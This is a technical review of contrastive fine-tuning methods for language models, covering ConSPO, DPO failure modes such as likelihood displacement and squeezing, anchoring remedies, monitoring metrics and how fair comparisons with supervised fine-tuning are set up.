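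ConSPO replaces GRPO's objective with a softmax loss that compares each right answer with all the wrong answers to the same question. It scores answers by log-probability per token and uses a margin that grows during training. The softmax should push hardest on right answers whose scores are still close to those of the wrong ones, whereas GRPO initially gives every right answer in a group the same weight.

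| Model | Before | GRPO | DisCO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (four benchmarks) | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |

On a 32-billion-parameter model, ConSPO scored 63.0 and GRPO 60.2. The lead is consistent, but the explanation for it is doubtful because the experiments used a temperature of 10, while scores per token usually differ by less than 1. In the earlier comparison of four losses, a temperature of 0.3 gave the three negatives softmax weights of 0.62, 0.06 and 0.0004. At a temperature of 10, the weights are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22. The loss therefore barely distinguishes hard negatives from easy ones, and its push hardly weakens as the good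 answer's score rises above theirs.

At that temperature ConSPO is nearly the same as DisCO's basic objective with log-probability scores. The main difference is the weight on each question, which is about $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ wrong answers and so favours hard questions. Replacing the softmax with a plain difference of averages lowered the 1.5B model's score from 44.4 to 42.7, the largest drop in the ablations. That variant is based on a formula that includes GRPO's square root, so the drop may come from the question weights and not from comparing scores.

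The effect of changing the margin gives a rough measure of the noise in the scores. The margin's final value is 0.01, which at a temperature of 10 changes the push by less than 0.1%. Removing it still lowered the average by 0.3 points, and keeping it fixed throughout training lowered the average by 0.5, so differences of that size are probably due to chance. The paper also tested every method every 100 steps and reported the best result for each, which inflates all the scores.

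ConSPO samples from the current model throughout training, so it too is reinforcement learning. Its run on Qwen3-4B-Base comes closest to replacing SFT, because that model had only been pretrained and its average score rose from 18.4 to 34.0 without any demonstrations. But ConSPO was compared only with other reinforcement learning methods. Without a run of SFT on the same model's correct answers, it is unclear how much of the 15.6-point gain depended on the incorrect ones.

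## How contrastive training goes wrong and how to notice

Because most contrastive losses depend only on the gap between scores, the loss can keep falling while the model gets worse at producing good answers. For example, SPIN declined in later rounds, and discriminative fine-tuning collapsed at $\gamma = 1$. Most research on these failures uses DPO, but they can occur with any loss that lowers the probability of some answers.

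### The good answer loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls and the preferred answers nevertheless become less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace it to the gradients. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is a small positive number, so to first order

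$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The gap grows by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred answer gains probability only if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, in which case a large overlap lowers both probabilities. If the preferred answer has the larger gradient, a large overlap can raise both, which is a problem when the goal is to make a harmful answer rare.

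Overlap is large when two answers share most of their tokens. For example, two solutions may differ in one digit and then continue with the same words. Before the digit, the contexts are identical, so the two pushes cancel. At the digit, the right digit gains $C(1 - p_w + p_l)$ in log-probability, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the right and wrong digits. If the two probabilities are equal, the gain is $C$.

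The loss comes after the digit. Suppose the next shared token has probability 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one, with a single alternative token in each case. The good answer pushes the shared token's logit up by 0.1, and the negative pushes it down by 0.4. The analysis by Yuan and colleagues in effect lets a change to the logits in one context carry over fully to the other. The net push is then −0.3 on the shared token and +0.3 on the alternative, which changes the shared token's log-probability in the good answer by

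$$C\big(0.1 \times (-0.3) - 0.1 \times 0.3\big) = -0.06\,C.$$

Seventeen such tokens outweigh the gain at the digit. One wrong digit early in a long solution can therefore make the whole correct solution less likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the correct one rose. It fell when both answers ended in "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients also became more similar as the shared ending grew. But their measured overlap stayed below the threshold at which the formula predicts a fall, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

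### When the opposite answer gains

Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
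| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, since the probability went to the same word in another spelling. The other rows include words of opposite meaning because of how the network computes logits. It turns the context into a vector, and each token's logit is the product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a toy example with a single axis, "Never" is at −2, "No" is at −1 and "Yes" is at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, which points towards "Yes". A step of +1 lowers the logit of "Never" by two, lowers "No" by one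 and raises "Yes" by one.

The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers and preferring refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

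To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues add up the network's hidden vectors along each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score means the two answers are more similar by this measure. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict how much probability was lost. In the refusal experiment, DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again with larger shares. The filter therefore discards most of the pairs, and it favours those whose answers are easy to tell apart, although similar answers can teach finer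 distinctions. Training on similar answers makes it more important to use a loss function that protects the preferred answer's probability.

Some decline in log-probability is normal when both answers come from the reference model, because the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference, averaged over all the reference's samples, is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must therefore lower the preferred answer's probability. This does not follow, because the preferred answers can still gain probability if the rejected ones lose enough.

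### Pushing against an answer that was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland describe another way good answers lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size 1 against one option in a softmax lowers that option's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other option's logit by that other option's probability. The logit of the most probable of the other options therefore rises the most.

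The next table shows the effect of such a push on four possible outputs. A is the model's most likely output, B is the good one and D is an unlikely negative. The last column shows the effect of pushing B up and D down at the same time.

| Output | Before | Push against D | Push against A | Push D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
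| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing against D lowers D's probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103, nearly all of which comes from B and C. Pushing against A raises the probability of all the others. Pushing against a negative is therefore most harmful when the model already assigns it low probability.

The squeeze disappears in the last column because the pushes proportional to each output's probability cancel. They cancel only where the good answer and the negative have the same prefix. After the two diverge, the negative's tokens appear in contexts that the good answer never reaches, so no matching upward push offsets the squeeze.

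Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO runs on fixed preference pairs. At each position in the preferred answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen during SFT (from −130 to −90). During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell, and that of the other answers they tracked fell too. More SFT before DPO made the decline steeper, as the theory predicts for a model that has become more confident.

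*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, also attributes training failures to easy negatives. DPO's gradient shrinks once a pair is well separated, but the paper argues that the gradient on the negative is often still too large. Samples from the current model are less prone to this problem than old answers from another model, because the current model assigns them higher probability.

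Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so the squeezing effect is weaker when DPO pushes them down. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the standard one in 47% of comparisons before DPO, 65% after two epochs, 69% after four and 67% after six. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47%, 52%, 60% and 54%. The approach suits datasets in which even the rejected answers are reasonable, but would be a poor choice if they contain insecure code or planted errors.

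*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

### What negatives do over a whole run

One step's effect need not persist through thousands. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tests this by taking the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and looking back along the run. At each saved checkpoint, it measures whether the upward and downward halves of the loss would make those final answers more or less likely. The measure is the product of two gradients,

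$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the final answers. A positive value means that this half of the loss moves the model towards them.

In DPO runs on UltraFeedback, the upward push on preferred answers moved the model towards its final answers on prompts of the same kind, while the downward push on rejected answers had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the upward push had the larger effect early in training and the downward push had the larger effect later. In reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO, the downward push consistently moved the model away from its final answers, which may help it keep exploring alternatives.

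The answers a model gives at the end of training are not necessarily good, so the study also removed each half of the DPO loss during the phase when that half pushed the model away from those answers. Win rates fell in both cases. Negatives therefore seem to be useful early in training, even when they push the model away from its final answers.

The study's improved method, controlled DPO, is hard to reconcile with that result. It gradually shifts all the weight from the preferred answers to the rejected ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule uses no rejected answers for the first 100 steps and only rejected answers after step 200. The harmful ablations did almost the same thing, removing the rejected answers up to step 120 and the preferred answers from step 180. However, controlled DPO also doubles the weight of whichever answers remain, and it blends the two kinds between steps 100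 and 200.

Even so, the gains are large. On Qwen3-1.7B, alternative schedules won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, while ordinary DPO won 72.1%. On Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, while ordinary DPO won 67.1%. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons with no correction for length, so longer answers could account for some of the difference.

### Overruns, early stops and repetition

When the negatives are longer than the good answers, a model can reduce the loss by making every token less likely. Suppose the good answers have 100 tokens and the negatives 200, and every token in both loses 0.05 in log-probability. The good answer's total falls by 5 and the negative's by 10, so the gap grows by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even though both answers have become less likely. In real data, Razin and colleagues noticed that the pairs with high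 CHES scores, which cause the most displacement, often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one.

Contrastive training can teach a model to stop at the wrong point, because the model ends an answer by producing an end marker, which is a token like any other. If the negatives are shorter than the good answers, training makes their early end markers less likely, and the model may run on. If the negatives are longer, training makes text past a natural stopping point less likely, and the model may stop too soon. The model can also lower the loss by learning other superficial differences, such as formatting or the missing end marker in truncated negatives.

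Repetition has a different cause. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes the model's most likely tokens so dominant that it repeats simple phrases in a loop.

None of this shows up in the log-probabilities of fixed answers, so detecting it requires sampling from the model. Useful measures are the median length, the share of answers that reach the length limit, the share of repeated four-word sequences and the frequency of common openings, each compared with the demonstrations. The first remedy is to check the length and form of the pairs when preparing the negatives. Scoring by log-probability per token removes the incentive in the example above, and an SFT anchor trains the model to put the end marker in the right place.

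### Correct alternatives disappear

A negative that is actually correct teaches the model to avoid a good answer. But correct alternatives can become less likely even when every negative is an incorrect answer. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred answers lost probability faster than the preferred answers did, because only the exact wording of the preferred answers received a direct upward push.

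*SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing also limits reinforcement learning, since a model that concentrates on its dominant tokens stops finding other lines of reasoning. Single-sample accuracy can hide this. If A is the right answer to half of the questions and B to the other half, the push against D in the table above raises single-sample accuracy from 45% to 47% but lowers the chance that at least one of eight samples is right from 92% to 85%.

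Measuring accuracy over both one and eight samples, or counting the distinct correct solutions, reveals the narrowing. Where no checker exists, one can track the log-probabilities of a few rephrased good answers instead. Removing false negatives, drawing fresh samples, and limiting how much the loss can change the model all help.

### Keeping the good answer probable

An SFT anchor strengthens the upward push without changing the downward one. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the overlap is 5. The table shows the change in each log-probability after one step, in units of $C$.

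| Upward push relative to downward push | Good answer | Negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

A moderate anchor makes the good answer's probability rise instead of fall, but a stronger one also raises the probability of the negative. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a ratio of 1.5 here and, to first order, never moves either answer's probability in the wrong direction.

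There is good evidence that anchors keep preferred answers from becoming less probable, but mixed evidence that they improve the quality of the model's answers. On a summarisation dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred answers became less probable under DPO and more probable under several methods with an anchor. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an anchor prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the training pairs raised refusal rates more.

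DPO-Positive applies extra pressure only when the good answer has fallen below its starting probability. In the notation used for DPO, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big).$$

While the good answer's probability is below its starting value, the loss pushes it up $1 + \lambda/\beta$ times as hard as it pushes the bad answer down. Once the probability recovers, the extra term vanishes and the loss is the same as DPO's. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the preferred summaries became steadily more probable under this method. But in the discriminative fine-tuning experiments, where it appeared as DPO-p, it scored below plain SFT, so making good answers probable, though necessary, does not guarantee a good model.

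### Limiting the push on negatives

The other approach is to weaken the downward push. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that with ordinary log-probability, this push grows as the rejected token becomes less likely, because the force on the token's logit is one minus its probability. DPO counters this by giving a pair less weight as its gap grows, but the gap stays small when the two answers are nearly identical. In the paper's example, two sums differ only in the last token, which has probability 0.8 in the right answer and 0.05 in the wrong one. The paper gives the gap as 1.2 in base-10 logarithms, which is 2.8 in the natural logarithms that DPO uses. If the two answers started out equally likely, $\beta = 0.1$ shrinks that to 0.28, and DPO still pushes with a weight of 0.43, close to the initial 0.5.

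Their bidirectional negative feedback loss makes the push fade for each token separately. For a rejected token whose probability has fallen from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$, the force on its logit, before dividing by the answer's length, is

$$\pi\,\frac{1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, this push drops from 0.4 to 0.07, while the ordinary push rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Preferred tokens get the usual SFT push when their probability is at or above its starting value. The loss needs no pairs and adds no settings to tune.

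It does not remove squeezing altogether. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 still gets a first downward push of 0.99, and the other tokens still gain in proportion to their current probability. But the push fades quickly, to 0.1 by the time the token's probability reaches 0.001.

Mao and colleagues trained three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and report results comparable to the best preference methods on two chat benchmarks, with much smaller drops on four reasoning benchmarks. On WildBench, their Gemma-2-9B model had an Elo rating of 1186, against 1181 for both DPO and SimPO, a gap that corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons. The main benefit is therefore that the model keeps more of its reasoning ability. All three models had already been through instruction training, so the experiments do not test the loss as a replacement for SFT.

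Early stopping is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has only indirect support. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the preferred answers gained probability before they lost it, so a checkpoint near the peak in probability avoids most of the displacement. Their win rates compare two models trained for the same number of epochs, so the peak in win rates at four epochs is not evidence for stopping there. A sensible rule is to save checkpoints often and choose among them by the quality of sampled answers on held-out prompts, not by the training loss.

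### What to log

Checking a fixed set of about 500 held-out prompts every few dozen updates is enough to spot most of these problems. Recording the same quantities during a plain SFT run gives a useful comparison.

| Quantity | Warning pattern | Likely meaning and first response |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer's log-probability, total and per token | Falls while the gap grows | Displacement. Read samples to see what replaced it, then add an anchor or remove the most similar pairs |
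| Negative's log-probability | Rises together with the good answer's | Entanglement or too strong an anchor. Reduce the anchor if the negatives are harmful |
| Negative's log-probability | Keeps falling long after the pair is well separated | The push does not fade. Use a bounded loss or fresh negatives |
| Probability of the model's favourite token at each position of the good answer | Rises while the good answer's falls | Squeezing. Replace very unlikely negatives |
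| Log-probability of rephrased good answers | Falls much faster than the original's | The model is losing correct alternatives. Check for false negatives |
| Length of sampled answers and share that reach the limit | Drifts away from the demonstrations | The model is exploiting length. Match the pairs by length |
| Repeated phrases and common openings in samples | Increase | Degeneration or a formatting shortcut. Return to an earlier checkpoint and inspect the negatives |
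| Accuracy with one sample and with eight | The first rises, the second falls | Variety is shrinking. Stop earlier or weaken the push on negatives |
| Rate of the behaviour that training should produce, such as refusals | Falls while the loss improves | Probability has moved to answers of opposite meaning. Stop and look for pairs whose two answers do the same thing |

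## Testing the gain over supervised fine-tuning

A contrastive run can avoid all of these failures and still do no better than plain SFT. The reported gains are often small (about one point for discriminative fine-tuning), and ordinary training choices can change scores by much more. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on 215,000 instruction examples and varied only the number of passes over the data. Going from two passes to six raised IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 and lowered MATH from 37.3 to 30.0. A contrastive method can therefore appear better or worse than SFT because of the settings chosen for the SFT run.

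### A fair test

Every method should start from the same model and use the same prompts. Four arms are enough to locate the source of a gain:

| Arm | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Shows whether a method taught the model something or only did less damage than SFT |
| SFT | The demonstrations | Gives the usual baseline |
| SFT on filtered data | The good answers that the contrastive method uses | Measures the value of better data |
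| Contrastive method | The same good answers, plus negatives | Measures the value of the negatives and the loss |

The filtered SFT arm matters whenever a checker, judge or reward model helps to pick the answers. Without it, any gain from that selection would be attributed to the contrastive loss. Methods such as SPIN use only demonstrations and unchecked samples, so they have nothing to filter, and their main baseline is well-tuned SFT on the demonstrations.

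A fair comparison tunes the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as thoroughly for SFT as for the new method. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards On-Policy SFT* that doubling every token's loss is roughly the same as doubling the learning rate, so using the same learning rate for every method is unfair to those that rescale the loss. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, but it does not cancel weights that differ between tokens or shrink during training.

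The compute budget should include sampling the negatives. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on existing solutions took about 33 GPU-hours, while the methods that sampled 16 answers per problem took 190 to 870. One DPO run on their instruction-tuned model used as much compute as six SFT runs.

Several seeds are necessary because the differences between methods are small. Suppose each method's scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With one run of each method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1 point, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Five runs of each reduce the standard error to 0.44 points.

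Few published experiments meet all these conditions. Sarangi and Sinha's document-search experiment comes close, although its contrastive losses had a wider search than SFT.

### Infilling code with and without negatives

When a programmer pauses, a code editor may use a small model to fill a gap in the code, and the model sometimes uses a function or variable that doesn't exist. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 such gaps from real projects and used the developer's own code as the positive example for each. Three stronger models wrote the negative examples, each with one plausible mistake, such as a nonexistent method name.

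The experiment compared SFT, DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, by training Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models on the same data. SFT used only the developers' code from that data. The table shows the percentage of completions that exactly match the developer's. Delulu is a benchmark of gaps in code where models are prone to invent names, and the other two columns show results on general infilling.

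| Training | Delulu, 3B model | Delulu, 7B model | API calls, 7B model | Multi-line Python, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 42.9 | 53.9 | 16.1 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 22.9 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 3.4 |

ORPO's lead over SFT on Delulu amounts to 20 completions out of 1,950 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. The paper's error ranges cover repeated generation from one trained model, not repeated training, so this is a tie. SFT gets the same result without negative examples and processes half as many answers.

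Erfanian and colleagues attribute the tie to the difficulty of their negatives, which they say makes the curated good answers carry most of the preference information. But they did not select the main training set by difficulty, and SFT did not use the negatives. A simpler explanation is the position of the errors. Each negative shares a prefix with the good answer and first departs from it at the planted mistake. SFT already lowers the probability of the likely wrong tokens there, as it did for "11" in the 9.11 example, so the negative adds little.

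A separate experiment did use difficulty to choose the training data. It rated a gap as harder when more of three judge models missed the planted mistake. SFT on 5,000 easy gaps gave 32.7% on Delulu, while medium gaps gave 37.4% and hard ones 37.7%. Negatives might help to select good demonstrations even if they never enter the loss. But all three runs left the 7B model below its starting score of 42.9%, and a run on 5,000 gaps drawn without regard to difficulty scored only 18.7%. With so much unexplained variation, the five-point difference between easy and hard gaps is hard to trust.

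Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to completions that run past the end of the gap. But cutting every completion to the correct number of lines raised the 7B model's score only from 24.2% to 25.8%. Displacement is probably a large part of the problem, because the two answers in each pair are nearly identical. ORPO's SFT term helps prevent displacement.

### When the good answers are weaker than the model

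The developers' code was usually better than what the models would have written, so imitation helped. Contrastive training has a clearer advantage when the answers treated as good are worse than the model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that training on the difference in quality between two weak answers can improve a model, even when SFT on the better one would make it worse.

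A question with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, shows how this could work. Suppose the model in training is right 70% of the time, and two weaker models are right 60% and 40% of the time. SFT on the better of the weak models trains the model to be right 60% of the time, which is a step down. Now pair the weak models' answers and always prefer the one from the better model. The preferred answer is right and the rejected one wrong in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of pairs, and the reverse holds in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. Pairs of identical answers have no effect. At the minimum of the DPO loss,

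$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.36}{0.16}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a right answer rise from 70:30 to 84:16. The reference model makes this possible because training moves the model from its own starting level instead of pulling it to the level of the data. If the two weak models were equally good, the odds would not change. If they differed mainly in length or style, training would exaggerate that difference.

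The large-scale test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained with SFT. DPO with preferred answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct gave an average score 0.4 points higher than DPO with the official Tülu 3 preference data, whose preferred answers came from much stronger models. With preferred answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, although Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3, a later family of open models, built preference pairs on the same principle.

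Both sides of the Tülu comparison use DPO after SFT, so the result supports using contrastive training after SFT, but not in place of it. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred answer mattered most in DPO data. Pairs of weak answers with a clear gap in quality are therefore probably useful when good answers are unavailable, but no better than good answers when they are available.

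### Teaching a model to avoid one answer

Negated questions should suit contrastive training, because the answer to avoid is known. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that language models often still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on 14,951 pairs of plain and negated questions.

SFT trained the model on a substitute answer borrowed from another question of the same type, such as another capital. DPO trained the model to prefer the substitute to its original answer, and unlikelihood training only penalised the original. All methods included a loss term that kept the model's answers to the plain questions unchanged. The table covers held-out questions that the model had answered correctly in their plain form. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

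| Training | Gives a new answer | New answers of the right kind | New and of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 90.9 |
| SFT | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

DPO and unlikelihood taught the model to avoid "Madrid" but not to name another city. More than half of DPO's new answers were of the wrong kind. DPO had good substitutes to learn from, but its loss only requires "Madrid" to become less likely relative to the substitute, so the probability removed from "Madrid" can go to other answers. SFT directly trains the model to produce the substitute.

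SFT's weakness is the low variety of its answers, though the measure may exaggerate it. If the test takes the most probable answer, a model that spread its probability evenly over many cities would still name the same one every time. SFT's failure is clearer where the correct answer to the plain question was also the model's favourite answer to negated ones. There, SFT lowered the share of new answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. The model had learned to give a favourite answer rather than to exclude the correct answer to the plain question. In this case, a negative example carries information that the substitute answers do not.

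Yoon and colleagues' own method, ALiT, avoids the problem by building a better target. It enlarges the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's logits until another token has the highest logit. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the plain question, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. Negation lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1. ALiT multiplies these changes by 2.67 and applies them to the plain question's logits, which gives 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 4, the same margin "Madrid" had for the plain question. ALiT then trains the model to match the resulting distribution.

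The experiment does not settle how well the contrastive losses work. All methods used the same learning rate, and DPO started without an SFT stage on the task. Gemma also answered only 22% of the plain test questions from this source correctly. Unless the training set excluded Gemma's wrong answers, many of the negatives were acceptable answers to the negated questions.

### Better data or a better loss

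Zhang and colleagues come closer to the fair test. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each method and reported the GPU-hours, including sampling. The prompts were mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For the filtered arm, each model wrote 16 solutions per problem and was trained with SFT on the best one that passed a check. They chose the pairs for DPO and SimPO from 16 samples in the same way.

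The table averages the paper's scores for competition mathematics, general mathematics and general reasoning. The last column gives the cost for the instruction-tuned model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 40.1 | 46.1 | 50.4 | 33 |
| SFT on the best of 16 samples | 38.0 | 49.3 | 52.2 | 191 |
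| DPO | 38.9 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 198 |
| SimPO | 35.5 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 190 |
| SFT on hinted solutions | 41.2 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 140 |

The choice of training answers matters more in this experiment than the choice of loss. On the two models that had already been post-trained, DPO scores 2 to 3 points higher than SFT using DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but SFT using the models' own filtered samples achieves nearly all of that gain. Compared with SFT on these filtered samples, DPO scores 0.9 points higher on the pretrained model, 0.4 lower on the instruction-tuned model and 0.4 higher on the reasoning model.

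The solutions from DeepSeek-R1 were correct but unlike the models' own writing, and training on them harmed the two post-trained models. Filtered samples avoid this mismatch, but they offer nothing for problems that the model never solves. Hinted decoding, the method behind the last row, tries to fill that gap. It blends two versions of the same model, one that sees the reference solution ($p_I$) and one that sees only the problem ($p_m$):

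$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_I + \lambda \log p_m, \qquad \lambda = \min(1, \beta H)$$

up to normalisation. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the version with the solution is about the next token. Where several wordings would do, $H$ is high and the model writes in its own style. Where the next token is settled, as with a number in a calculation, the reference solution guides it. Zhang and colleagues used this only for problems that the model had failed on its first attempt, then discarded solutions with wrong final answers. On the instruction-tuned model, this raised the competition score to 36.6, compared with 33.9 for SFT on its first attempts alone. A negative tells the model what not to write on such problems, but a hinted solution shows it a full correct answer.

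In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report results that favour contrast much more. Their group fine-tuning uses eight answers per problem: one demonstration, three from a larger teacher model and four from the model itself. A rule-based reward scores each answer, and the scores determine the training update for each answer as in GRPO. A second component weakens the update on tokens the model gives low probability. They removed each component in turn on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and obtained the following averages over three benchmarks:

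| | SFT on demonstrations | Group contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token weights | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Low-probability tokens weakened | 42.1 | 49.0 |

Contrast adds nearly 7 points with either weighting. The teacher's data cannot explain this, since adding it to SFT raised the average over six benchmarks by only about one point. But the comparison doesn't include SFT on the model's own correct samples. Group fine-tuning had a reward that marked which samples were right, and SFT did not. The advantage also depends on the starting model. Over the same six benchmarks, group fine-tuning beat SFT with teacher data by about 7 points on the two Qwen models, 4 on a Llama model and less than 1 on DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct.

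### Reweighting tokens without negatives

The smaller effect in that table, from weakening the push on improbable tokens, needs no negatives at all. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, take the idea further in dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability that the model already gives the token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

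The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the multiplier as a constant. Under SFT, the upward push on the demonstrated token's logit is $1-p_t$. Under dynamic fine-tuning, it is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the probability is one half. A token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 from SFT and 0.0099 from dynamic fine-tuning. The model therefore learns most from tokens to which it already assigns moderate probability, and almost nothing from very unlikely ones.

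Dynamic fine-tuning improved mathematics scores much more than SFT did. Over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after dynamic fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also trained on four sampled answers per question. In that experiment, DPO scored 23.2, no better than the 24.0 from SFT on the correct samples, while dynamic fine-tuning on the correct samples scored 35.4.

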